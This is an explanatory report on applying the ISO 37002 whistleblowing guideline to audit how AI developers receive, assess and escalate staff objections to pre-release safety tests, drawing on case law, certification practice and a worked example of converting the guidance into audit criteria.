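# Using ISO 37002 to audit how AI developers handle staff safety concerns

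## What ISO 37002 is and how it is built

ISO 37002 is an international guideline on whistleblowing management systems, which organizations use to receive, assess, act on and close reports of wrongdoing. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a worldwide federation of national standards bodies, published it in July 2021 as guidance for organizations of every type and size. Companies that build advanced AI employ people to look for faults in a model before release, and an auditor can use the standard to examine how such a company handles what they find.

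A researcher might think that a safety test does not support a planned release, perhaps because the testers had too little time or the model did well only on questions close to its training data. She accuses nobody of misconduct. An auditor who arrives six months later would want to know where she could take the objection, who received it, whether somebody able to judge it did so, and how the company treated her afterwards. The auditor would also ask whether and when the objection reached someone who could still hold back the release. Most of this information would be in a well-kept case file. But the file may not show whether the objection reached the people who decide on the release, because a company can log an objection, thank the researcher and close the case without anybody telling them.

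### Origin and status

ISO's Technical Committee 309, which deals with the governance of organizations, wrote the standard, according to the foreword of ISO's *Whistleblowing management systems* (2021). The British Standards Institution (BSI) holds the committee's secretariat, according to CIR Magazine's *ISO publishes whistleblowing standard*, and BSI claims to have led the development. Member bodies voted on a first full draft, ISO's *Whistleblowing management systems* (2020), between June and August 2020. ISO put the final draft to a vote from 26 April to 21 June 2021 and published the standard on 27 July. Part of the 2020 draft is still free online, but an auditor should not quote from it because some of its definitions differ from the final ones and its contents list has no clause on planning changes to the system, which is clause 6.3 in the published edition.

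Wim Vandekerckhove, a business ethics professor, led the group that drafted ISO 37002. He said in GAN Integrity's interview *ISO 37002* that the group began with a gap analysis of five existing national standards, from Australia, Japan, Britain, Canada and France. The standards did not contradict each other, he said, but each had its own emphasis and they left a lot out.

The British one was presumably PAS 1998:2008, a code of practice that the whistleblowing charity Public Concern at Work wrote with BSI. BSI (2014) published the charity's evaluation of the code after a workshop with 97 participants in London. The charity judged that the content was still best practice, apart from an outdated account of UK law, but noted that the code did not cover training, investigations, communications or auditing arrangements. ISO 37002 has headings for training, communication and internal audit, and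 it defines investigation.

The 2021 edition is still current. The Serbian standards body's catalogue lists ISO's text at stage 90.93, "Standard confirmed", dated 30 July 2026. The Swedish catalogue lists the same edition as in force, and the British one marks it "Current". Standards Australia's *Whistleblowing management systems* (2023) is an identical national adoption, so an Australian auditor using it has the same guidance.

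### A management system and its cycle

ISO defines a management system as the set of linked elements an organization uses to establish policies, objectives and the processes for achieving those objectives. These elements include structure, roles and planning. A hotline or an intranet policy alone does not meet this definition. Speeki, a company that sells assessments against the standard, lists "policy without a system" among the gaps it regularly finds. In these cases the organization has a written policy, sometimes a very detailed one, but no defined way to sort incoming reports, no audits and no management reviews. Speeki gives no figures for how often this happens, and it has an interest in finding gaps.

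Such systems are based on the plan-do-check-act cycle. *ISO 37002:2021 Whistleblowing management systems*, a white paper from the training and certification company PECB, recommends this cycle for putting the standard into practice. When planning, the organization works out who might report what, writes a policy, assigns roles and sets objectives. It then runs the system and handles the reports that come in. Later, it checks the results through measurement, internal audit and management review. It then acts on what it found and repeats the cycle.

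Suppose an AI developer sets an objective of giving every safety report a first assessment within five working days. A year later, it finds that first assessments typically take twelve days, because only one person on the case team can interpret model evaluation results. Management trains two more people, and the developer checks the following year whether that helped.

The cycle is good at this sort of repair, but it misses whatever the organization did not plan for. ISO defines effectiveness as the extent to which an organization carries out its planned activities and achieves its planned results, and under a note to the definition of "objective", the organization sets its own whistleblowing objectives. If no objective covers whether safety objections reach the people deciding on a release, the developer can run the cycle correctly for years and never learn that objections stop at the compliance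 department.

### The clauses

ISO's management system standards share a "harmonized structure", with the same order of clauses and much of the same vocabulary. Twenty of the thirty definitions in ISO 37002 come from this shared vocabulary. Clauses 1 to 3 cover the scope, normative references (there are none) and definitions. Clauses 4 to 10 contain the guidance.

| Clause | Starts on page | What its headings cover |
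|---|---|---|
| 4 Context of the organization | 7 | The organization's situation, the needs of interested parties, the scope of the system |
| 5 Leadership | 9 | Governing body, top management, whistleblowing policy, roles, delegated decision-making |
| 6 Planning | 13 | Risks and opportunities, objectives, changes to the system |
| 7 Support | 14 | Resources, competence, training, communication, records, data protection, confidentiality |
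| 8 Operation | 20 | Handling of reports in four steps, protection of the people involved |
| 9 Performance evaluation | 28 | Monitoring and indicators, internal audit, management review |
| 10 Improvement | 31 | Continual improvement, nonconformity and corrective action |

The page numbers come from the contents list of ISO's 33-page edition and give a rough idea of which clauses get the most emphasis. Operation (clause 8) takes up about eight pages, support about six, and planning little more than one. The four steps of clause 8 are receiving reports of wrongdoing, assessing them, addressing them and concluding the case.

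Under Clause 4, the organization decides what the system covers and who may use it. Vandekerckhove called this choice the key thing about applying the standard, and he pointed out that many people who work in a company's buildings are contractors. The choice matters for an AI developer because its contractors might include outside testers, who can know as much about a model's weaknesses as the staff do.

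The choice of scope also changes the meaning of other terms in the standard, such as "top management". The term normally means the people who direct and control the organization at the highest level, but under a note to the definition, it means those who direct the part of the organization the system covers if the system doesn't cover all of it. A developer that set up its system for a single research division could follow every provision on top management without involving anyone who decides on releases.

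Clause 5.3.3, "Delegated decision-making", is also easy to misread. WeMoral's *ISO 37002*, an explanatory article from a vendor in the whistleblowing field, links it to documented levels of authority for the people who decide in a case and to their freedom from conflicts of interest. Those are decisions about handling the report, such as whether to investigate, whom to inform and when to close the case. None of the headings in clauses 4 to 10 refers to the decision that a report is about, such as the release to which the researcher objects. Headings are weak evidence of what the clauses contain, but an auditor should not take "decision-making" in the contents list as a sign that the standard covers the decision being reported.

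Readers have to pay for the full text of ISO 37002, which the Swedish standards body sells for 2,202 kronor. Standards Australia sells its adoption of the standard for 175.82 Australian dollars. A public preview contains the introduction, scope, definitions and clause headings, so anyone can check this report's account of the standard's origin, four steps, terms and forms of reporting against ISO's own words. Public information about what ISO recommends in clauses 4 to 10 comes mostly from companies with something to sell, chiefly PECB, Speeki and WeMoral, and every statement here about the content of those clauses relies on them.

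They agree on the main points but tend to make the wording stricter. PECB and Speeki both report that the guidance uses "should", yet Speeki does so in a chapter titled "What ISO 37002 Actually Requires". Anyone who wants to cite a clause in an audit finding needs the purchased text.

### Trust, impartiality and protection

ISO bases the standard on three principles but doesn't include them among the thirty terms it defines. We therefore have to infer their meaning from the clauses, as described in secondary accounts.

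According to a sentence WeMoral quotes from clause 5.1.2, trust depends on whether staff and others with a stake in the system believe that management supports it and expect managers to follow the procedures. Even when a policy is excellent, the researchers it covers may assume that nothing will come of using it. Evidence of trust therefore has to come from staff, and PECB mentions surveys as one way to verify it.

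Impartiality means that those who handle a report are free of bias. Speeki says bias can be towards the person who reports, the person accused, or the organization's commercial interests. Bias towards commercial interests is the most likely problem at an AI developer, where an objection to a safety test may threaten a launch date and the people best able to judge the objection may have spent months working towards that date.

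Protection covers more than the person who reports. Vandekerckhove stressed that it also applies to the accused, and Speeki adds witnesses. A technical disagreement may have no accused, but it usually involves another party, such as the team that designed the test, which also has a reputation to lose and is entitled to a fair hearing.

According to ISO's introduction, the three principles "overlay all elements" of the system, and WeMoral paraphrases clause 4.4 to the same effect. The principles therefore apply to more than investigations. For example, if the head of the product group edits the yearly summary of staff reports before it goes to the board, the system has an impartiality problem in the part covered by clause 9, even if every investigation that year was fair. An auditor who looked only at case files would miss this problem.

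### Open, confidential and anonymous reporting

A note in the definitions distinguishes three ways to report:

- In open whistleblowing the person gives their name and does not ask anyone to keep it secret.
- In confidential whistleblowing the recipient knows who is reporting but discloses the identity to nobody beyond those who need to know, unless the person consents or the law demands it.
- In anonymous whistleblowing the information arrives without a name.

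Another note allows an organization to call this "speak up" or "raise a concern" instead, so an auditor should look for the function under whatever name the company uses.

Whether to offer anonymous reporting was contested during the drafting. Andrew Samuels, who represented BSI in that work, said in EQS's *ISO 37002 whistleblowing standard* that the text sets out the options and leaves the choice to the organization. According to WeMoral, clause 7.5.5 says that organizations that permit anonymous reports should warn people that anonymity can limit both the investigation and their own protection.

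These categories fit the researcher in the example somewhat loosely. She has probably already voiced her doubts in a meeting or in a comment on the test report, which is open reporting whether or not anyone treats it that way. If she now uses a confidential channel, her objection may still identify her, because only a handful of people know the test well enough to make it.

Confidentiality can also get in the way of escalation. An executive needs the technical detail to weigh the objection, but that detail points to the employee who raised it. The handler then has to judge whether the executive has a need to know or whether to ask the employee for her consent. If the handler does neither and keeps the report within the case team, her identity is protected but her concern doesn't reach the executive.

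### Who decides at an AI developer

Developers differ in how they decide on a training run or a release, and the process changes as they revise their safety frameworks, the published rules on which model capabilities require which safeguards. Typically the chief executive or a small group of executives decides. An internal safety group reviews the test results and advises them. A board committee oversees the process, often after the fact, and its power to stop a release varies.

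In ISO's vocabulary, the executives are "top management" and the board is the "governing body", which holds ultimate accountability for the whole organization. ISO also gives board committees as an example of a governing body. None of the thirty terms corresponds to the internal safety group. The closest is the "whistleblowing management function", the person or people with the responsibility and authority to operate the reporting system. According to Speeki, whistleblowing programmes in many companies belong entirely to compliance, legal or human resources.

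At an AI developer built that way, the researcher's report would go to people who have no part in the release decision and perhaps no regular contact with the safety group that advises on it. According to Speeki's summary of clause 5.1.1, the standard also gives a role to the governing body, here the board, which should approve the whistleblowing policy, set objectives for the system, and review information about how it operates at planned intervals. A board committee that reads a summary of reports every quarter would follow that advice, but the model could still be released three weeks after the researcher objected.

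## Whether a technical safety disagreement counts as wrongdoing

An auditor has to settle early which concerns the reporting system is meant to handle. If the researcher's objection to the safety test is not a report of wrongdoing, the company could ignore it without breaking its whistleblowing procedure. ISO 37002 defines wrongdoing in clause 3.8 and whistleblower in clause 3.9.

### The two definitions

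ISO 37002 defines wrongdoing as "action(s) or omission(s) that can cause harm" and does not mention intent, fault or a broken rule. In a note, ISO gives a non-exhaustive list of examples that includes breaches of law, breaches of the organization's own policies, gross negligence, and acts or omissions that put public health and safety at risk. Under a second note, the wrongdoing or the harm can be in the future.

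Read literally, the definition of wrongdoing in clause 3.8 covers almost everything an AI developer does, since any release of a capable model can cause harm. The clause sets no minimum for how likely or serious the harm must be. Likelihood and seriousness appear only in a note on triage, the first assessment of a report, where they help decide how to treat a report already in the system. Any limit on which reports the system accepts has to come from the ordinary meaning of "wrongdoing", the definition of a whistleblower, or the scope the organization sets for its system.

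ISO 37002 defines a whistleblower as a person who reports "suspected or actual wrongdoing" and reasonably believes that the information is true at the time. A note to the definition says that a reasonable belief is based on what the person has observed, experienced or learned, and would also be held by someone else in the same circumstances. The person must therefore reasonably believe the information but need only suspect wrongdoing. This distinction matters in a technical dispute, where both sides often accept the facts, such as how long the testers had or what the model scored, but disagree about what follows from them.

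### Three cases

Three invented cases show where the definition is clear and where it isn't:

- **The skipped test.** The safety framework demands a test before release, and the company releases the model without running it.
- **The over-read result.** The company runs the test, but some staff think the result doesn't support the conclusion that management draws from it.
- **The research dispute.** Staff disagree about whether a line of research is too dangerous to pursue.

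The skipped test clearly fits ISO's definition of wrongdoing, which lists a breach of policy as an example. ISO defines a policy as an organization's intentions and direction as its top management formally expresses them, and a safety framework that the executives have adopted fits that description. The researcher doesn't have to show that anyone broke the policy on purpose. If another team ran the test without telling her, she still counts as a whistleblower as long as she reasonably believed it had been skipped.

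But this depends on what the framework required on the day of the release. If the company had dropped the test from the framework a week earlier, nobody would have breached it, and her objection would be that dropping the test was unsafe. An auditor who accepts only reports of policy breaches would have to reject that objection. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025), a set of comments on proposed whistleblower protections for AI staff, warns that a law limited to such breaches would discourage companies from adopting strong policies. A company that writes both its safety framework and the scope of its reporting channel has the same incentive to avoid strong policies.

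The over-read result could count as wrongdoing only under the example about risks to public health and safety. The action would be the release, and the possible harm would be that the model helps somebody do something dangerous because the company took a weak result as proof that it needed no further safeguards. Each step is open to argument, but the example covers a "risk of harm", so the researcher doesn't have to prove that the harm will happen. Wrongdoing would be much easier to establish if the test team had left out unfavourable runs.

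Other guidelines with similar wording can give a different answer. The International Chamber of Commerce's whistleblowing guidelines, ICC (2022), also start from acts and omissions that can cause harm, and add concealing them. But they describe even the "broadest sense" of wrongdoing as workplace misconduct. An honest misreading of a test isn't misconduct, so a company that borrowed this wording would have grounds to exclude the over-read result.

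The research dispute is the hardest to classify as wrongdoing. Future harm counts, but "this direction is too dangerous" may not identify a particular act or how it would cause harm. A similar question arose in US law in the Federal Circuit case *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008). The head of the US Park Police was removed by her employer after she told a reporter and a congressional staffer what a tight budget meant for her force. A federal board treated her statements as a policy disagreement. The appeals court said that a policy disagreement can also disclose a danger to public safety, and sent the case back for the board to consider that separately.

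The Federal Circuit used two examples from a Senate report to show which disclosures are protected. A general complaint that the Environmental Protection Agency does too little for the environment is not protected, but a nuclear engineer's allegation that a reactor's cooling system is inadequate is. The court named the likelihood, timing and severity of harm as factors. Congress has since amended the statute, so the case is more useful for its reasoning than as a statement of current law. By that reasoning, a general objection to a research programme would not be protected, but an objection that next week's experiment relies on a containment measure that failed last month would be.

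Complaints in a British hospital case closely resemble those in the first two invented cases. Therese William, a consultant who treated newborn babies, complained that a colleague had failed to hand over patients, that her department had rejected a feeding guideline she had spent four months writing, and that an audit showed high rates of a serious bowel disease. An employment tribunal accepted only the complaint about the handover as a disclosure of danger to health, and the Employment Appeal Tribunal found no legal error in that decision (*William v Lewisham and Greenwich NHS Trust*, 2024).

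The tribunal's reasons matter more than the tally. It found that William had not suggested that the guidelines the department chose instead would endanger anyone, and that she had misstated what the audit compared. Neither point would count against a researcher who reports the test result accurately and explains how relying on it could hurt people.

### Harm or guilt

One argument for reading "wrongdoing" broadly is that the wording tests for harm rather than guilt. Another is practical, because ISO's protections depend on the same word. Detrimental conduct has to relate to whistleblowing, which is the reporting of wrongdoing. If a researcher's objection falls outside "wrongdoing", her manager could give her a poor performance rating for raising it, and the handlers could correctly conclude that this was not detrimental conduct.

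Vandekerckhove, who led the drafting, told WhistleB (2021), a vendor of reporting systems, that organizations dismiss reports too quickly, for instance because a compliance officer decides that something is "not compliance". In the GAN Integrity interview, he estimated that around 50% of reports mix a personal grievance with a matter of public interest, and said organizations don't handle these well enough. A technical disagreement is a different kind of mixture, but a handler who is looking for fraud or harassment could also dismiss it too quickly.

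The case for reading "wrongdoing" narrowly rests on how people react to the word and how many reports a channel can handle. A researcher may readily say that a colleague's test is weak but be unwilling to report him for wrongdoing. A colleague who learns he has been reported has reason to defend the test instead of re-examining it. Safety teams also argue about results every day, and a channel that took in every such argument would have more cases than its handlers could read. These predictions are plausible, but the effects have not been measured, and a company can lessen the reluctance to report by giving its channel a milder name, as ISO allows.

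But a milder name doesn't change what the handlers look for. ISO defines an investigation as a process for establishing whether wrongdoing has occurred, is occurring or is likely to occur. An investigation of the over-read test result might find no wrongdoing because everyone acted honestly, and the company could then close the case without anyone deciding whether the test supports the release.

The broad reading of "wrongdoing" is better for deciding who may use the whistleblowing system and whom it protects. The narrow reading is still a good reason not to handle a disputed test as if it were a suspected fraud.

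### Dissent, voice and whistleblowing

Scholars generally define wrongdoing more narrowly than ISO does. *Reporting Misconduct of a Coworker to Protect a Patient*, a study of nurses and nursing students, quotes the usual definition of whistleblowing, in which members of an organization report "illegal, immoral, or illegitimate practices" to people who may be able to do something about them. *Structures and practices of whistleblowing in healthcare*, a literature review, limits wrongdoing to intentional acts, professionally inappropriate behaviour and omissions, but notes that legislation also covers risks to patient safety. The over-read result would fit poorly under either definition.

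A technical safety disagreement easily counts as dissent. Kassing (1998), in *Development and Validation of the Organizational Dissent Scale*, defined organizational dissent as the expression of disagreement or contradictory opinions about an organization's practices, policies and operations. This definition doesn't require anyone to have done anything wrong. Dissent can still be a matter of conscience, and *Employee Anonymous Online Dissent* gives whistleblowing as an example of dissent with an ethical motive.

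"Employee voice" comes from a separate body of research and means challenging how things are done in order to improve them, when the job doesn't require it. According to *A qualitative study of speaking out about patient safety concerns*, which looked at intensive care units, staff have many more chances to use voice in everyday work than to blow the whistle. They are likely to turn to whistleblowing after something has gone wrong and only when other efforts have failed.

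On this account, the same objection can begin as voice and end as whistleblowing without any change in its technical content. This fits what Vandekerckhove said in the GAN Integrity interview, that only around 8% of people go outside the organization immediately, and that the others who go outside have first tried more than once to raise the concern internally. Often they have been neglected rather than retaliated against. An auditor who examines only the formal channel will therefore tend to see objections late, after a meeting or two has failed to deal with them.

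The usual scholarly definition of whistleblowing also requires a recipient who may be able to act, and Kassing's category of articulated dissent likewise involves speaking upward to people who can. ISO's definition has no such condition. A researcher's report to a case team with no influence over releases therefore counts as whistleblowing under ISO 37002, although a scholar might say it hasn't yet reached the kind of recipient that whistleblowing requires.

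### Reasonable belief when experts disagree

The reasonable-belief test is easiest to apply to plain facts, such as whether somebody ran an evaluation. It is harder to apply to what an evaluation result means, because researchers have no settled method for predicting from a score how a model will behave after release, and two competent people can disagree about the same data. ISO's note calls for a belief that a person in the same circumstances "would" also hold. It doesn't specify whether a belief qualifies if half the team would hold it and half wouldn't.

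American courts use more lenient wording, which allows for more than one reasonable conclusion. The Federal Circuit (2017) asked whether a disinterested observer who knew the essential facts that the employee knew or could readily have found out "could reasonably conclude" that those facts showed wrongdoing of a kind the law covers.

Agreement among colleagues would be a poor measure of whether a safety concern is reasonable at an AI developer, because the few people who understand a test may have designed it together. A US federal board once held that an employee's belief was conclusively reasonable if he knew about the conduct, sincerely believed it was gross mismanagement, and similarly placed employees agreed, according to *White v. Lachance*, a Department of Justice brief. The Federal Circuit reversed the board's later decision in the same dispute because the board had not properly evaluated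 whether the belief was reasonable.

Experts are held to a higher standard when they allege wrongdoing. In *Korashi v Abertawe Bro Morgannwg University Local Health Board* (2011), the Employment Appeal Tribunal gave the example of a healthy young man who dies during a simple operation. A layperson might reasonably suspect a breach of duty, while an experienced surgeon who knows the risks might not. The tribunal said the surgeon's view deserves respect, but he should look at the records before making the accusation. Similarly, an AI researcher should read the test report and whatever results she can get. If the company has restricted her access, not having seen the rest shouldn't count against her.

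She also has to say more than that the release is unsafe. In the Employment Appeal Tribunal's *Capeling v TFX Group Ltd* (2026), a sales manager at a medical device company had reported that some contractors had no written contracts and that this put patients at risk, but never explained how. The tribunal held that a general assertion of risk was not enough, and that in any case someone with her position and knowledge could not reasonably have believed that the missing contracts put patients at risk.

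It would be a mistake to borrow the US legal test for gross mismanagement, which requires an employee to disclose an error so serious that it is "not debatable among reasonable people". The Federal Circuit describes an employee named Elkassir who understood his manager's reason for adding layers of review but disagreed with it. An administrative judge concluded that he had no reasonable belief in gross mismanagement. A researcher who objects to a safety test usually understands the other side's reasons too, so hardly any technical disagreement would meet the legal standard. In *Chambers*, the Federal Circuit confined this standard to gross mismanagement and said that the Merit Systems Protection Board was wrong to apply it to dangers to public safety.

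These cases concern legal protection against an employer, and a company can require less before it considers a concern. Under British law, a worker already has to meet a lower standard when she goes to her employer than when she goes outside, as the Employment Appeal Tribunal explained in *Korashi*. For an internal system, an auditor could reasonably ask whether the facts are accurate as far as the researcher could check them, whether she has explained how harm might follow, and whether a competent colleague could share her view. Because "could" is looser than ISO's "would", the auditor should state openly that this is a chosen criterion. The auditor can apply all three criteria without deciding who is right about the test.

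### Choosing the scope

ISO 37002 lets each organization set the scope of its whistleblowing system, so an auditor can't treat a narrow scope as a departure from the standard in itself. But before opening any files, she can agree in writing with the company which concerns the audit will follow, including those the whistleblowing system excludes. Otherwise the company could later classify an awkward objection as "technical". The starting point is the wording of the company's own policy, and OpenAI and Anthropic have each published one. There are three workable arrangements.

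The simplest arrangement is a single channel for all concerns. Staff don't have to work out whether they are reporting misconduct or disputing a result, and the same protections apply to both. The drawback is that triage needs someone who can tell a serious objection to a test from a routine one. The auditor should check which concerns the handlers rejected and why, since they can reject most technical concerns at the first assessment even if the policy accepts every kind.

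A company can instead keep one channel but give technical safety disagreements their own category. On the intake form, staff would state which decision the concern affects and what evidence supports it, without being asked to name a wrongdoer. Vandekerckhove told WhistleB that some organizations do something similar, using their reporting technology to run a "question channel" as well, and that the questions are easy to answer because they aren't allegations. A disputed safety test needs more than an answer about company policy, so concerns in this category would have to go to technical review. The company would also need to promise explicitly the same protection it gives people who report wrongdoing, or staff might lose that protection by choosing this category.

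The third arrangement is a separate procedure for technical dissent, like those in nuclear regulation and spaceflight, linked to the whistleblowing system. Whistleblowing triage can send a report to another procedure, as Vandekerckhove noted in the GAN Integrity interview, and the dissent procedure should send a case to the whistleblowing system when somebody hides a result or punishes the person who questioned it. Each side may wrongly assume that the other has the case. An auditor can check for this by asking both sides for their lists of transfers and comparing each entry with the date when somebody on the other side accepted the concern.

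## Turning guidance into criteria an auditor can test

Suppose the auditor learns that the researcher's objection waited three weeks for a first assessment. ISO 37002 recommends assessing reports, but the auditor can't call three weeks a failure unless somebody has set a time limit that binds the developer. Such a limit is an audit criterion, and a guidance standard doesn't supply audit criteria.

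### Recommendations and criteria

ISO's advice on auditing management systems is in a separate guideline, ISO 19011. The current edition, ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), is the fourth. It is dated May 2026 and replaces the 2018 edition. BSI describes it in its catalogue entry (2026) as a response to the shift towards remote and hybrid audits.

The 2018 edition defined audit criteria as a set of requirements against which the auditor compares objective evidence. They can come from a law, a contract, a standard, or the organization's own policies and procedures. An audit report that cites the definition should use the wording in the 2026 edition.

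ISO's drafting rules use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. An organization can depart from a recommendation without breaching a requirement. Speeki calls the difference "really semantics" and advises companies to do whatever a "should" sentence describes. A company can choose to follow that advice, but an auditor can't make that choice for it.

A usable criterion has to bind the developer and specify what evidence would count as a failure. Replacing "should" with "shall" does only the first. "The organization shall assess reports promptly" is binding, but two auditors could disagree about whether a three-week delay was prompt.

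### What an ISO 37002 certificate is worth

TÜV NORD, a German certification group, says that ISO 37002 is not certifiable, but Austria's national standards body, Austrian Standards, sells "ISO 37002 certification". The client chooses the scope, which can be a single site or division. The certification body carries out an on-site audit, annual monitoring audits and later a recertification audit. Austrian Standards says the auditors assess how far the client implements "the requirements contained in the standard", but ISO 37002 is a guidance standard and contains no requirements.

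Speeki says that guidelines are not certifiable, but it also offers a three-year certificate of conformity to the guidelines.

According to Speeki, the audit for its certificate starts with a one- or two-day review of documents, and the whole process takes three to four months on average. Auditors typically interview case handlers, investigators and people from human resources, legal, compliance and the governance bodies. They may also test the reporting channels and review closed cases for impartiality and fairness. The typical interview list omits the people who raised the concerns and the executives who decide on releases, unless those executives sit on a governance body.

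Accredited certification bodies must follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, which sets requirements for auditing and certifying management systems. They must use competent auditors, carry out the first audit in two stages, return at least once a year and recertify every three years. They may not sell management system consultancy. An accreditation body, usually a national one, checks that they follow these rules.

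Accredited certification is worth more than the ISO 37002 certificates that Austrian Standards and Speeki offer, even though the timetable, its least valuable part, is much the same. An outsider has checked the accredited certifier, and every client has to meet the same published requirements. The meaning of an ISO 37002 certificate depends on how its seller interpreted each "should" in the standard.

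A reader of such a certificate should ask for the list of criteria, the scope, and the name of any accreditation body. They should also ask whether the accreditation covers this certificate, since an accredited firm can also sell unaccredited services. If the seller won't show the criteria, the reader can conclude little more than that an outsider examined the system.

### Where criteria can come from

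The simplest source of audit criteria is the developer's own policies. A developer can make ISO 37002's recommendations testable by writing them into a binding policy. It then can't object that the auditor invented the criteria, and staff can read what the company has promised them. However, the developer chooses what to promise and can withdraw a promise that becomes inconvenient. The auditor should therefore record which recommendations the policy omits and which version of the policy was in force when the developer received each concern.

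Alternatively, the auditor and the client can agree on criteria for a particular audit when they choose which concerns to follow. They can borrow from public benchmarks such as the Future of Life Institute's scoring rubric. But the client is paying for the audit and benefits from lenient criteria. It helps if the board approves the criteria, rather than the managers whose work is under review, and if the auditor publishes them with the findings.

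A third possibility is to audit against a requirements standard and use ISO 37002 as background. ISO's introduction to the guideline mentions this use. Two requirements standards are relevant to an AI developer.

Clause 8.3 of ISO 37301, the standard on compliance management systems, covers raising concerns and requires an organization to have a process for reporting attempted, suspected or actual violations of its compliance policy or obligations. The process must be visible and accessible, accept anonymous reports, keep reports confidential and protect the people who make them from retaliation. Compliance obligations include rules that an organization has chosen to follow, so a skipped test would come under the clause if the developer had committed to the safety framework that required it. The over-read result probably wouldn't, because someone can misjudge a test without violating anything.

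ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems, is broader. Its control A.3.3 calls for a process to report concerns about the organization's role with respect to an AI system throughout the system's life cycle. Nobody has to allege a violation, so all three invented cases would fit. But the control is a single sentence, and a company may exclude it if it justifies the exclusion. The accompanying guidance is more useful because it recommends qualified staff, powers to investigate and timely escalation to management, though these are again "should" statements.

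Either standard lets the developer seek accredited certification and gives readers a basis for comparing companies. But an auditor who has to cover a whole management system may spend little time on one clause. Any finding of nonconformity must also cite the requirements standard, so a departure from ISO 37002 isn't enough.

One legal incentive to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 has disappeared. Colorado's 2024 AI law would have given companies a defence against the state's attorney general if they followed a recognized framework such as ISO/IEC 42001 and also found and fixed their own violations. The state replaced that law in May 2026, before it took effect, and the new law has no such defence, according to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026).

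### Assurance and the five tests

The remaining option is an assurance engagement under ISAE 3000, the international standard that accountants and other practitioners use for assurance on matters other than historical financial information. The developer can measure its own system against the criteria and have the practitioner give an opinion on the result, which is called an attestation engagement, or the practitioner can do the measuring in a direct engagement. The opinion can give either reasonable or limited assurance. Reasonable assurance takes more work, and the practitioner concludes whether the system meets the criteria in all material respects. For limited assurance, the practitioner states only whether they found anything that suggests a material problem.

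ISAE 3000 sets out five tests of whether criteria are suitable, and these are useful even to auditors who never work under it. ISO 37002, used as published, meets some of these tests better than others.

| Test | Criteria pass if | ISO 37002 without conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | They help the intended users make decisions | Passes for users who want to know how the company handles reports |
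| Completeness | They omit nothing that could reasonably affect those decisions | Doubtful for a board that wants to know whether objections reach the people deciding on a release |
| Reliability | Different practitioners would reach reasonably consistent results | Fails, because practitioners would differ on what counts as following a recommendation |
| Neutrality | They are free from bias | Passes as written, but the developer can tilt the result through its choice of scope |
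| Understandability | The intended users can understand the results | Mostly passes, though readers may take "wrongdoing" to mean misconduct |

Under ISAE 3000, a practitioner can presume that criteria are suitable if a recognized body of experts, such as ISO, issued them after a transparent process and nothing indicates otherwise. ISO 37002's failure on reliability indicates otherwise, so the presumption doesn't hold. ISAE 3000 also rules out vague descriptions of expectations as criteria. Converting the guidance into testable criteria can fix the reliability problem by adding limits and definitions. Fixing completeness requires adding a criterion about the release decision itself.

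For an AI developer, the best arrangement probably combines two of these routes. The developer adopts and publishes specific commitments, and an independent practitioner then tests whether it kept them. The developer can't dispute criteria it has adopted, and outsiders can see how demanding they are.

### A worked conversion

Triage makes a good example. Under ISO's definition, the handler categorizes the report, takes any early measures, sets its priority and assigns it to somebody. The definition has no deadline and doesn't say who is qualified to do this. For technical safety concerns at an AI developer, the recommendation to triage reports could become this requirement:

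> The developer shall complete a first assessment of every technical safety concern within five working days of receiving it and before the release it is about. The assessor shall be able to interpret the test in question and shall not have designed or run it. The assessor shall record which decision the concern affects, when that decision is due, how urgent the concern is and why, and who will deal with it next.

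The developer also has to define when it "receives" a concern, or every sceptical comment on a test report would start the time limit for a response. A concern could reasonably count as received once somebody has sent it to the reporting channel or asked a manager in writing to pass it on. The two sides might also agree a cut-off of one working day before a release, so that an objection sent an hour before launch doesn't put the company in breach. Later concerns would still be subject to the five-day limit.

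**Evidence.** The auditor needs the original message with its system timestamp, the assessment with its edit history, and the release time from the deployment log. The test report's list of contributors shows whether the assessor worked on the test, and an interview helps establish whether they understood it. A status field marked "triaged" isn't enough, because anyone can set it without assessing the message.

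The auditor should examine every concern from the past year that relates to a release, since there will seldom be too many to read. For the rest, a large enough random sample will do. If a developer received 200 other concerns and mishandled ten of them, a random sample of 20 would miss all ten about one time in three. A sample of 51 would miss all ten slightly less than one time in twenty.

Both samples come from the company's register, so they can't include a concern that nobody registered. The auditor should therefore also take written objections from release-review documents and managers' messages and check whether the company assessed each one that met the definition.

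**Threshold.** For concerns about a release, one miss is a nonconformity. For the others, the developer must meet the requirement in more than 95% of cases. If the auditor finds no misses among the 51, that supports the claim at the usual 95% confidence level. If the auditor finds one, they read all 200. Another developer could defend different choices than five days and 95%, but the developer must adopt its criteria before the audit period starts. If the parties agree them afterwards, the first audit can report how the company performed but can't fairly call a late assessment a breach.

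The developer fails on a concern if the assessment came late, if the assessor had worked on the test or couldn't interpret it, or if the record omits the affected decision or the next person to handle the concern. A missing timestamp is also a failure, since otherwise poor records would improve the result. A low priority is not a failure if the assessor gave reasons for it, even if the auditor would have set a higher one, but the auditor can report the disagreement separately.

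A developer that passes has shown that a competent person read each objection in time. It could still assign the objection to somebody who never tells the executives, so the auditor needs another criterion to detect this.

Compare a conversion that looks just as strict:

> The developer shall maintain a documented procedure, approved by top management, for the timely assessment of all reports by suitably qualified persons.

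If a criterion requires a developer to "maintain a procedure" for assessing reports, the developer can pass without ever assessing one. The auditor asks for the procedure, finds the chief executive's signature on it, confirms that staff can open it on the intranet, and records conformity. Auditors can catch this problem before the audit begins by trying each draft criterion on an invented bad case, such as a company that leaves a researcher's objection to a model release unread until after the release. If that company would pass, the criterion tests only paperwork.

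### Who could commission an audit

A developer's board can commission such an audit at any time. Legal demand for AI audits is also growing, but lawmakers have paid more attention to who audits than to what the auditor measures. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology industry association, told a panel in December 2026 that lawmakers first need to define what an AI audit would measure and against which standards, and he suggested drawing on bodies such as ISO (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption*).

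Of the three states with laws on frontier AI, only Illinois requires annual independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, 2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and build the largest models must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must have access to technical expertise in model safety, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report.

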